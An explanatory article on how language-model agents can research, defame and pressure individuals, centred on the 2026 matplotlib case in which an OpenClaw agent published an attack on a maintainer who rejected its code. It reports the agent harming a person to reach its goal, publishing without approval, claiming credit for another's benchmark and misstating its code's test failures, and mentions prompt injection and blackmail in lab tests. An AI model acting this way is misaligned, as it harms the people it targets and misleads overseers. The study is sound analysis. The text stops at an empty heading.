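# Automated generation of personalised persuasion and harassment by language models

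## What personalised attacks are and what language model agents can do

Automated personalised persuasion and harassment is the use of language models to write messages or public texts that single out one person, often using facts the software has gathered itself. A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and can therefore write new text in answer to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people type requests to a language model. Developers have also connected models to web browsers, email and publishing accounts, so the software can look a person up, write about them and put the result online in one run. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh (2026), a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, recounts how such a program published a blog post attacking him in February 2026 after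 he rejected its code.

Poison-pen letters, smear campaigns and blackmail are much older than computers. They used to take so much work that most people weren't worth targeting.

### Two senses of "personalised"

A personal attack is a text meant to damage a named person's reputation or to pressure that person. The target is the person the text is about. Anyone may read it, including neighbours, colleagues or a future employer. Tailoring means fitting a message to the traits of the person who will read it, and it need not involve an attack. For example, a charity tailors its appeal when it writes about flood defences to a donor who lives beside a river.

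Researchers study personalised persuasion and harassment separately, and results for one do not carry over to the other. An experiment on whether tailored messages change readers' minds gives little information about how much a public attack harms its target.

In threats and blackmail, though, the target is also the reader. Shambaugh imagines people receiving a text message full of intimate details about their lives, with a demand for $10,000 in bitcoin to keep an affair secret. Because the message is about the target and only the target has to believe it, the same research supplies both the secret and a sense of what they fear. Shambaugh points out that some people would pay even if the accusation were fake.

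An invented example helps to distinguish four easily confused words for what such texts do. Marta, a pharmacist, also chairs the committee that allots stalls at a town market, and she rejects a baker's application.

Persuasion tries to change what someone believes or does through reasons or appeals to feeling, and leaves them free to say no. For example, the baker learns that Marta organises the school fair and writes to her about the families a bread stall would draw. Harassment is repeated, unwanted conduct that distresses or intimidates a person. The baker harasses Marta if he keeps writing to her, at home and at the pharmacy, after she has asked him to stop. Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to other people, that damages someone's reputation. The baker defames Marta if he falsely claims on the town forum that she took money from a rival. Calling her a poor chair would be an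 opinion, which the law generally treats more leniently. Coercion uses a threat to force a choice. If the baker threatens to send Marta's employer the record of her old drink-driving conviction unless she gives him a stall, that is coercion even though the conviction is real.

A single campaign can involve several of these. For example, the false forum post becomes a means of coercion when the baker offers to delete it in return for the stall.

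### The work behind an attack

Someone who attacks Marta in public has to find facts about her, pick out the damaging ones, build an argument from them, publish it and get people to read it.

Finding the facts once meant visiting courthouses and newspaper archives, talking to former neighbours, or hiring a detective. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went, whom they met and what they bought, from spying, which records what they said. Before the internet, even surveillance required somebody to follow the person around, and Schneier argues that the need for human labour has always limited spying. If Marta writes online under a pseudonym, the researcher also has to link her account to her real identity, which is called deanonymisation. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale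 online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe this as building a profile of the anonymous writer from their posts, then matching it to a known identity. On messy, ordinary text, both steps required skilled investigators, who reserved the effort for high-value targets. The researcher then compiles the findings into a dossier, a report on one person drawn from many sources. Volunteers who read machine-written dossiers on themselves estimated that the equivalent human work would take a median of 30 hours, according to Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*.

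Most facts about a person are dull, and selection means reading through them to find the few that could hurt. For example, a form Marta filed nine years ago might conflict with what she told a meeting last spring. A keyword search can miss the conflict because the two documents may share no words. Finding it requires understanding what both documents mean, which only a person could do before language models.

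The attacker then uses the facts to build an argument against the target. Two devices recur in the cases that follow. Hypocrisy framing means arguing that a person's past conduct contradicts a rule or value they now invoke. For example, the attacker might point out that Marta refused the baker for missing a deadline but once filed a form late herself. Such an argument can rest entirely on true facts. Motive attribution means explaining a person's decision by a hidden feeling or interest instead of the reason they gave. The attacker might claim that Marta refused the baker because she envies the baker's success, not because of the deadline. Marta can hardly disprove this, because it is a claim about her mind. Writing either kind of argument well used to take a competent writer an evening or so.

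Publishing was once a serious obstacle because a newspaper or printer had to accept both the text and the legal risk. The web removed most of that obstacle long before language models existed. Spreading is the stage an attacker controls least. Automated accounts can post the same text in a hundred places, but other people still have to choose to read it and pass it on.

The effort required in the early stages has protected nearly everyone. This protection is called practical obscurity, the privacy people have because public facts about them are scattered and hard to collect. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in a 1989 case about whether journalists could obtain one man's FBI rap sheet, the compiled list of his arrests, charges and convictions. The journalists' side argued that each entry had once been in a public court record. According to Salem Press's account of the ruling, the Court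 accepted this for the sake of argument but still found a privacy interest, because the entries were spread across different courthouses and many decades and would be very hard to locate and compile. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* quotes the Court's conclusion that the interest in keeping rap sheets obscure "will always be high".

Paleka and colleagues point to similar reasoning in European and American court rulings. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to drop from its search results a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts. The court reasoned that a search engine can intrude on privacy by gathering data, even when every source is public. American courts have also treated long-term tracking of a person's movements as a search under the Fourth Amendment, although anyone on the street could have observed each movement.

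These rulings restrain a government agency that holds a file on someone, a search engine that indexes one, and police who assemble one. They do not cover a private person who gathers scattered information about someone, which mattered little while gathering it was expensive. Lermen and colleagues argue that the obscurity of pseudonymous accounts rests on the assumption that identifying the people behind them costs too much, and that this assumption no longer holds. Paleka and colleagues report that software matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the price. When the cost falls that far, people lose their practical obscurity even if no new facts about them become public.

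### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page or retain information between sessions. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a browser or a code-hosting account, and takes many steps towards a goal without needing approval for each one. The operator is the person who sets up and runs the agent.

A program connects the model to its tools in a loop. It first sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and an input for it, such as a web search and the words to search for. The program runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which may then output an instruction to open one of the pages. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The model needs only a browser to find facts and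 a blog account to publish, and choosing facts and writing an argument are ordinary tasks for it.

The agent can continue work over weeks because the program saves notes to files and feeds them back at the next session. A timer starts the loop at intervals, even if nobody has sent a message.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw made this arrangement popular. It is a free, open-source agent framework that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the operator's own computer or a rented server and passes text to a separate language model, which may be a commercial one such as Claude or an open one that anyone can download. The operator talks to it through a messaging app. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) lists its three main parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools; "skills",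 text files that describe particular capabilities; and a "heartbeat", a timer that by default prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. The United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes how, between conversations, the software can read the operator's files, browse the web, send email and run commands on the machine.

Plain-text files shape how an OpenClaw agent behaves. The most important for this subject is the persona file, called SOUL.md, which tells the agent who it is and how to behave. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, explains that the file covers personality, values and communication style, and that the agent reads it at the start of every session. Other files hold long-term memory, daily logs and rules, such as when to speak and when to stay quiet. The agent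 can rewrite any of these files.

*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early OpenClaw activity, lists four sources of revisions to an agent's persona: the agent itself, the subagents it creates for particular tasks, its human owner, and an attacker using prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or message so that the model treats them as legitimate orders. The persona it describes can therefore drift far from anything the operator wrote.

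When the Bau Lab's own agents needed email, they installed and configured the software without anyone explaining how. According to its introduction on the lab's page, one agent, Mira, began by emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. The introductions come from the agents or their collaborators, so this evidence is anecdotal, and an enthusiastic greeting does no harm. But Mira contacted real people without being asked, and an unfriendly message would need the same tools.

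Operators often supervise their agents loosely. Shambaugh describes operators who start an agent and come back a week later to see what it has done, and adds that no central body can shut these agents down, because they run on free software spread over hundreds of thousands of personal computers. That claim holds for agents that run an open model on a private machine, but it is slightly too strong for agents that depend on a commercial model, because the company selling access can close the account.

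Moltbook is a discussion site, much like Reddit, where such agents post and humans only watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026. An agent joins by installing a Moltbook skill, which tells it to add an item to its heartbeat checklist: fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts by about 120,000 agents over 40 days and compared behaviour before and after changes to the site's instruction files. New rate limits and content filters immediately changed what agents did. Gentle advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Whoever writes that checklist can therefore influence thousands of agents that belong to other people.

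In the same data, conflict accounted for only 0.01% of the relations between comments and posts. This is poor evidence that agents are peaceful towards people, because Moltbook instructed them to be friendly and they were nearly always dealing with other agents. The figures on attention are more relevant to fears of a flood of machine-written attacks. 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, so posting in bulk did not bring an audience, at least on that site.

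### How much a person is involved

Not every post on Moltbook was an agent's own idea, and some people appear to have posed as agents there. Huamani interviewed Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026). Stewart thought the content was a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics chosen by humans. The number of participants was also misleading. The site listed more than 1.6 million agents in early February, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, and one of those researchers said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts.

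Attacks on a person vary in the same way, and three degrees of human involvement are worth keeping apart.

At the lowest degree of automation, a person writes the attack with a model's help. The baker pastes what he knows about Marta into a chatbot, asks for a sharper draft, reads all of it, corrects it and posts it under his own account.

An agent does much more of the work when a person orders an attack and leaves the execution to it. The baker names Marta and the result he wants, and the agent does the research, writing and posting. He may never see the text, but he chose the target and the purpose, and somewhere there is an instruction from him that states both.

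Finally, an agent may attack someone without being told to. Suppose the baker has told his agent only to get him a market stall. Marta's refusal stands in the way, so the agent produces a post attacking her as a step towards getting the stall. Models are usually expected to refuse requests they judge harmful, but that safeguard is less effective here because nobody has made a harmful request.

Real cases can fall between these. An operator who writes a combative persona file has made an attack more likely but has not ordered one. A stranger who plants instructions in a page that the agent reads may have ordered an attack without the operator's knowledge.

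It is hard to tell from outside how much a human is directing an agent. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to do so from the timing of posts. An agent left to its scheduled heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a human who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals less regular. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. A ratio below 0.5 counted as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Moltbook later went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach and cancelled every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, as one would expect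 if irregular accounts had attentive humans behind them.

The 15.3% is still probably too low, because agents do not post every time they wake up. If an unattended agent posts at random on one wake-up in ten, its ratio is about 0.95, and it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to fall below 0.5. Many accounts in Li's middle group may therefore have operated without any human involvement. The method also needs a long series of posts, but an attack on one person may consist of a single text.

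A single text gives little evidence of whether an agent acted on its own or a person directed it, because the words can be identical either way. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the post in the matplotlib case looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce on its own, but noted that it is also trivial to prompt an agent into such behaviour while staying in full control of it. The evidence that would distinguish these two cases is in the operator's instructions and the agent's logs, which are usually on the operator's own machine.

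## The 2026 matplotlib incident: an agent publishes an attack on a maintainer

Outsiders cannot establish whether a person ordered the attack, even though they have evidence that is seldom public. The agent posted a log of its steps, and the operator later published the persona file, which shows part of the operator's instructions. GitHub, the code-hosting site where the dispute took place, also kept a public record of what the agent's account did.

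### The code change and its rejection

Matplotlib is a free Python library for drawing charts. The volunteers who look after it, called maintainers, must accept each proposed change, or pull request, before it is added. Shambaugh says that matplotlib is downloaded about 130 million times a month, and that coding software had brought a surge of poor contributions for volunteers to review. The maintainers responded by requiring a human to take part in every contribution and show that they understand the change.

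Shambaugh had found a small inefficiency in how matplotlib combined columns of numbers. He described it in an issue, an entry on the project's public task list, and measured how much time a fix would save. He says writing this up took longer than fixing the code would have. He deliberately left the fix for someone else. The issue was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), and the maintainers use such tasks to teach newcomers how to contribute.

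A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, offered the fix. It changed three files and reported that the operation now took 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, a saving of 36%. Willison took the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile as a likely sign of an OpenClaw agent. The name matches that of Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

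Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code, because the issue was meant for human contributors. The maintainers later discussed the fix and decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected it from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that a human beginner would then have wasted their effort too, and that a technical rejection would have avoided the quarrel. But the maintainers reached their technical verdict only after Shambaugh had closed the request, so he could not have given it as his reason.

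### The attack and the agent's log

On 11 February 2026 the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words with Shambaugh's name in the title. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy and attributed his decision to insecurity. The agent then linked to it in a comment on the closed request, where Shambaugh and the other maintainers would see it.

A second post with the same date, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), logs the agent's work from the code submission to the attack. The first part describes ordinary programming. The agent read the issue, wrote a script to check that the replacement was safe, found three places where it applied, made the change and measured the result.

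After the rejection, the agent looked up Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched his past contributions to matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted changes that made the library faster, including one with a gain of 25%. It based its charge of hypocrisy on the contrast between that figure and the 36% gain from its own change. It then wrote the post, uploaded it to its website and commented on the pull request.

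The agent recovered from three problems. Its GitHub program did not run under its usual short name, so the agent called it by its full file path. It was unclear which of two folders the website software needed, so the agent saved the post in both. Its first comment contained a faulty link, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. Each of these errors would have halted a simple script. An agent can get past them because the loop feeds the error message back to the model, which can then try something else.

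The log ends with lessons, including "Research is weaponizable", and with plans to watch for Shambaugh's reply, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of rights for AI contributors. Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

A model wrote the agent's log, so the log can contain errors and does not reliably show why the agent did something. GitHub's records confirm the main public steps. The log is also incomplete. It mentions research only on GitHub, while Shambaugh says the agent searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used it in the post.

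### The apology and the operator's statement

The agent soon published an apology, and Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* preserves a copy. The apology's web address also carries the date 11 February. In it, the agent acknowledged that the project had kept the issue for new human contributors, called its earlier response "personal and unfair", and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. The agent left the attack online.

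The agent also kept submitting code to other projects and writing on its blog. Shambaugh quotes a later comment in which the agent claimed that its operator had told it to work things out with maintainers and stop wasting tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for, on arguments. The agent said this guidance came only after the matplotlib incident, but it also named itself as the one who had deployed it and given the guidance. Shambaugh advised readers not to trust the comment much.

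The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator told Shambaugh that they did not know why the agent had written the post, had not instructed it to attack him, and had not reviewed the text beforehand.

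In the middle of this denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, the operator is admitting to directing the agent, but the statements before and after this one are both denials, so the word "not" is probably missing.

The operator said they replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the angry reactions to its post. They did not explain why they let the agent run for another six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down and GitHub to keep its account as a public record. The account then went inactive.

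### How the operator set the agent up

The operator ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the hardware, and gave the agent its own accounts. This kept the agent from leaking the operator's personal files, but it did not protect the people the agent might write about, because the agent could still use its accounts to post to the public internet.

The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. A company can look for misuse only in the requests that reach its own models. If one company's model did the research and another's wrote the post, each would have seen only part of the attack. OpenClaw also has no central record that would show the whole attack. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) explains that OpenClaw stores all its data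 on the user's machine, with no server between the user and the agent.

The operator told the agent to create and manage its own timed reminders, rather than giving it tasks one at a time. These reminders prompted it to check for mentions of its account, find projects, propose changes to their code and answer comments. The operator also told it to build a website and blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. The agent therefore already had a place to publish and a standing instruction to write about its dealings with maintainers, so it needed no new permission to post an attack.

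The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. Typical messages were "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator could have used these reports to check what the agent was about to do, but routinely did not.

### The persona file

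Shambaugh compared the persona file the operator published with OpenClaw's default. The default already contains instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking for help, along with the line that the agent is "becoming someone". Rathbun's file is more forceful and opens with the statement that the agent is important and is "a scientific programming God".

Several of its instructions fit the attack. "Don't stand down" tells the agent to push back when it is right and not to let humans or other AI systems bully it. If the model treats a rejection as bullying, that line becomes a reason to retaliate. "Have strong opinions" tells it to stop hedging, and the attack stated guesses about Shambaugh's feelings as facts. "Be resourceful" tells it to search for answers before asking anyone, which fits digging through a stranger's history. "Call things out" encourages bluntness, and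 "Champion Free Speech" could justify publishing the result.

This reading is plausible, but it was made after the event. To find out which lines mattered, someone would have to run the same model many times with and without each one, and Shambaugh does not identify the model that wrote the attack.

The file also included some instructions to show restraint, such as "Charm over cruelty". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, but everything else was "fair game". The attack arguably broke the first part of that rule. The rule was probably weak because it left the model to judge what counts as being an asshole, and the agent presented its attack as a protest against discrimination. The file also had more instructions to be combative than to show restraint, and the combative ones were more specific.

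The file contains no instruction to harm anyone. Shambaugh also found no sign of jailbreaking, which means writing elaborate input to get a model past its trained refusals. Jailbreaks often involve layers of role-play or strange strings of symbols, whereas this file is a short character sketch in plain English. A company that screens for harmful requests or known jailbreaks would find neither here. Many well-meaning operators could write a similar file because they enjoy an agent with some attitude, and if this file was enough to produce the attack, theirs could produce one too.

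But the operator is the main source for the file. The agent published what looks like the same file, without the last several lines, in a post about its own configuration. Shambaugh counts the match as evidence that the file is genuine, but it is weak evidence because the operator had shown that they could upload posts to the agent's blog, and so could have supplied both copies.

It is also unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote each line. Shambaugh thinks some of the smoother ones resemble AI writing. The operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Two details cast doubt on this account. The file contained an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any change, so the operator should have been notified unless the agent ignored it. The free-speech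 line also misspells "amendment", and for that reason Shambaugh considers it one of the most human-sounding lines in the document.

### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, meaning that the operator did not order, review or approve the post. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or saw it coming and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an AI wrote the post or generated it manually with a chatbot. These figures are his personal judgment and are not based on a calculation.

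Shambaugh considers two versions of the 75% scenario. In one, the operator wrote a combative persona file and was careless about the consequences. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file until it became combative. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between, with the operator writing some lines, the agent adding others, and the operator finding the drama too interesting to stop.

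The best evidence against a person posing as an agent is the record of the account's activity, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract from GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, which one person could hardly have done by hand. It published the attack eight hours into that period, which also includes the code submission and the apology.

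The writing supports the same conclusion. The agent researched and published two posts of roughly 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than Shambaugh thinks a human could have. The posts have many habits of AI prose, including frequent dashes, bold type and short questions that introduce the next point. The operator's statement, by contrast, is full of spelling errors and wanders from subject to subject. Its apostrophes are curly, while those in the agent's posts are straight, which suggests that the operator drafted the statement in a word processor.

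In support of the impostor theory, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study as estimating that humans masquerading as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. This is Li's timing study, but Li's figure is a share of accounts, not of activity, and those accounts appeared to belong to people who were prompting their agents. Prompting an agent is a way of directing it, so the finding would support Shambaugh's 20% scenario instead of his 5% one.

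Irregular timing is poor evidence of human involvement. *Autoreflection* points out that an agent may act off schedule because another user mentions it, a service limit forces it to retry, or somebody shuts a laptop. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts still posting near the end of their Moltbook data. By their measure, 99 had irregular timing, yet the median gap between actions was under four minutes. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do. Regular activity around the clock, such as Rathbun's, is much stronger evidence of automation than irregular activity is of a human. Shambaugh's 5% estimate for an impostor may therefore be too high.

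This evidence does little to show whether the agent acted autonomously or under direction. If the operator had privately sent a one-line order in the seventh hour, the agent's overnight activity, writing speed and use of dashes would have been the same.

The evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack is thinner. The operator denied it. The agent apologised and did not attack anyone else, which Shambaugh considers inconsistent with an operator who wanted to stir up trouble. There was little reason to expect a dispute over a few microseconds to attract attention. The attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that no one was monitoring the blog. However, the operator is anonymous, had an obvious interest in playing down their role, and could have sent messages at any time during the 59 hours. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story became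 popular on the discussion site Hacker News. Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent, and a coin created after the attack is weak evidence of a motive for ordering it.

Journalists disagreed about how much of the story to believe. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way to know whether Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a human pretending to be one. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that the evidence pointed to an agent under direction, and advised readers to assume for now that stories of uncannily autonomous AI might be exaggerated.

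Sceptics can make a good case for doubting that the agent acted on its own. One reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts to be its own work, and suspected that a person was role-playing through it. Another noted that a person could have asked for an emotional response to discrimination rather than a hit piece, which a model might refuse to write. The claim that nobody sent such a message comes only from the one person who could have sent it. There is also a precedent on Moltbook, where Li traced six viral phenomena, including the agents' supposed religion and their manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account.

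The Moltbook precedent depends on Li's timing method and shares its weaknesses. The other arguments show that someone could have directed the attack and easily hidden their role, but not that anyone did. Models in Anthropic's laboratory tests have resorted to blackmail without being told to, so an unprompted attack is also plausible. Autonomy may still be the more likely explanation, but 75% is a high probability to assign when so much of the evidence would look the same whether or not someone directed the attack.

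The operator's habits also suggest that they may have triggered the attack without ordering it, which falls between Shambaugh's categories. By their own account, they usually answered reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me". If the agent reported Shambaugh's rejection and received that reply, the operator authorised a response without knowing what it would be, and their denial that they ordered an attack would be true.

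### How much the answer changes

Shambaugh argues that whether the operator ordered the attack matters less than many people think. If the operator did, anyone can use such software to research and defame a stranger, and one person with a hundred agents could harm thousands of people. If nobody ordered it, software attacked a person for standing in the way of its goal. He adds that if an agent can start behaving this way by accident, someone could easily make it happen on purpose.

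This is right for the target, since Shambaugh had to answer the same post whoever was behind it. Either way, the incident showed that an agent could research a person, write an attack and publish it within a couple of hours.

The answer matters much more for predicting how many such attacks there will be. If agents attack only when ordered to, the number depends on how many operators want to hurt someone. If a brash persona file is enough to prompt an attack, the number depends on how often agents with such files are refused, and maintainers reject poor contributions all the time. In that case, the number of attacks could grow very large without any increase in human malice.

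One of Shambaugh's readers, who was building a rival agent system, suggested that software should hold a post as a draft until the operator approves it. This would probably stop many unintended attacks if operators read the drafts, but an operator who wanted the attack would simply approve it. To be deterred, that operator would have to face some risk of being caught. In his own case, Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic, which he chose not to publish for fear of a witch hunt, so he overstates the problem when he calls such harassment completely untraceable.

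Authorship also affects who gets the blame. A commenter on Shambaugh's second post argued that uncertainty helps people who misuse these systems, because they can pass off deliberate behaviour as a software error. That excuse becomes easier to use if people stop asking who gave the order.

### Ars Technica's retraction and later developments

On 13 February the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about the incident that attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. He had not written any of them. One was a warning that agents can research individuals and publish personalised stories about them at scale. The quotations sounded like things he might have said, so a reader who did not check the blog had little reason to doubt them.

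TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports the explanation given by Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors. Edwards was in bed with a fever and used an experimental AI tool, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post. The tool declined because the post described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, and did not check it against the original. He said he and his co-author had written the article itself without AI.

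Shambaugh had also seen chatbots stop partway when he asked them to research the case, which he attributed to safety filters. Two of his readers offered a more mundane explanation. People had pasted a test phrase all over the agent's GitHub pages, and because that phrase makes Anthropic's models refuse, those models would stop when they browsed the pages, whatever the subject.

According to 404 Media, Ars Technica took the article down the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, admitted the fabrication and apologised to Shambaugh in a note published on 15 February. In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Maggie Harrison Dupré reported that the site had since dismissed Edwards. Ars Technica said on 27 February that it had completed its review, promised readers a guide to its use of AI, and declined to comment on personnel.

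Shambaugh regarded this as accountability working properly. The publication had a reputation to protect, readers knew whom to complain to, and the people responsible corrected the record within days. The agent's operator was anonymous and faced no comparable pressure.

Shambaugh's defence depended on unusual preparation. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had recognised Rathbun as one, so he did not have to fear an obsessive human coming after him. He had removed his personal details from data brokers, companies that collect and sell such information. He also had hours to spend that day drafting a reply. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent.

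Later coverage has mostly retold the story without resolving who was behind it. *Actuarial Review*'s "The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution", based on an interview with Shambaugh on 9 March, called his experience "agentic cyberbullying". In September, *Cyber Magazine*'s "MJ Rathbun" (2026) called the case "a stellar example of misaligned behaviour", a description that fits much better if nobody ordered the attack. Longterm Wiki's copy of the agent's apology has a badly mistaken summary, which describes a user who has made peace with matplotlib's design and offers tips on drawing charts.

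In a Mastodon post on 14 November, the researcher Matias (2026) linked to Shambaugh's account of the incident and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias expects both directed and unintentional cases to become more common.

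## How the matplotlib attack was argued: hypocrisy, motive and profile

Most of the facts in the attack on Shambaugh were accurate. Whether or not anyone directed it, the agent drew on real code changes, real timings and a real refusal, but its conclusion about his character does not follow from them.

### What the post argued

The agent put "gatekeeping" in the title, a word programmers use for keeping outsiders out of a community. In the opening lines, which Shambaugh reproduces, it denied that the code was rejected because it was wrong, had broken something or was bad. The only explanation it left was that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". Arguing by elimination works only if the list of explanations is complete, and the agent left out the one Shambaugh had given, that the task was meant for human contributors. The agent knew this, because Rathbun quotes Shambaugh's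 explanation in the log.

The agent based its charge of hypocrisy on Shambaugh's own record of at least seven accepted performance improvements. It concluded that he does "the exact same type of work" he had refused to take from it, and one line of the log sums up the charge by contrasting his 25% improvement with its own 36%.

The agent supplied a motive to explain why he would reject work like his own. It introduced the motive as what it thought "actually happened", which marks it as a guess. It then wrote an anxious thought about automation taking away his value and put it in quotation marks, as if he had said it. A few lines later it stated the guess as fact, calling it "insecurity, plain and simple", without having given any evidence. An apparent double standard also makes readers look for a hidden motive, and accepting that motive makes the double standard easier to believe.

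The agent described all this as a matter of justice, using the word "prejudice" in the post and "discrimination" in the log. Fuqua reports in *The Agentic Smack-Down* that it also urged the maintainers, in a comment on the closed request, to "judge the code, not the coder". The slogan is appealing because it resembles the principle that employers and officials should ignore a person's race or sex. But treating two applicants differently is unfair only when the difference between them is irrelevant to the decision. Whether an applicant is a person matters a great deal when the task exists to train people, even though it doesn't affect how fast the code runs.

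The agent also went beyond GitHub and took material from Shambaugh's personal website. It praised him for this material, then reproached him by saying he was "better than this". Such praise makes a critic look fair-minded and makes an ordinary decision look like a failure to meet the target's own standards. It also shows the target that someone has been researching him.

Near the end, the agent asked whether "we" would let gatekeepers like Shambaugh decide who may contribute, or would judge code on its merits. By then it had moved on from one closed request and was asking readers to choose a side in a dispute over the future of AI in programming. The choice is a false one, because a project can welcome machine-written code in general and still keep a few easy tasks for beginners.

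### Comparing 36% with 25%

The contrast between 36% and 25% is the most persuasive part of the attack, because it looks like a measurement and any reader can see which number is larger.

The agent's figure comes from timing one small operation in NumPy, the numerical library that matplotlib uses. The cut from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds saves 7.45, so a program would have to perform the operation about 134,000 times to save one second. (Fuqua puts the saving at "maybe 25 microseconds", which is more than the whole operation took.)

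The agent did not discover this saving and probably did not measure it either. The 36% appears in the log as a result of the agent's work, but nimble, a commenter on a programming forum, pointed out that the same figures were already in the issue the agent was answering, where Shambaugh had reported his own benchmarks. A new run on another machine would be very unlikely to produce the same times to two decimal places. The agent was therefore claiming credit for a saving that Shambaugh had found, and comparing it with the smaller saving in his accepted work.

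According to nimble, the issue contained two benchmarks. Only one requires broadcasting, in which NumPy first stretches a smaller array to match a larger one.

| Benchmark | Old time (microseconds) | New time (microseconds) | Reduction in time | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without broadcasting | 20.63 | 13.18 | 36% | 57% |
| With broadcasting | 36.47 | 27.67 | 24% | 32% |

The charge of hypocrisy relied on a contrast that would have disappeared if the agent had used the second benchmark and compared 24% with Shambaugh's 25%. The first benchmark may well be the right one for the places the agent changed, since the agent kept only those where the arrays already matched, but the second was also a reasonable choice.

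The last column shows that a 36% cut in running time lets the computer do 57% more of these operations per second, so "36% speedup" understates the gain. Shambaugh's 25% could also mean either a cut in time or an increase in speed. If it was an increase in speed, it corresponds to a 20% cut in time, and 20% is the figure to compare with the 36%.

The percentages here also describe different operations. Shambaugh's 25% comes from an earlier change to other code, which had its own starting time. If that code took 2,000 microseconds, a 25% cut would save 500 microseconds, about 67 times as much as the agent's change. Percentages don't show the absolute time saved, how often each piece of code runs, or the risk of breaking something, all of which matter.

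The agent's first attempt shows why the risk matters. In *First Open Source Contribution*, a post dated the day before the attack, Rathbun (2026) recounts how the agent wrote a script to replace all 52 uses of the old method across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost at once. The old method turns a simple list into a column when joining it to a table, whereas the replacement needs both to have compatible shapes. The agent then cut its proposal to nine replacements in four files (three, according to the log a day later), and the tests passed. So the statement that the code had not broken anything is true of the version Shambaugh closed, but the agent left out that an earlier version of the same request had failed.

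### The rule behind the rejection

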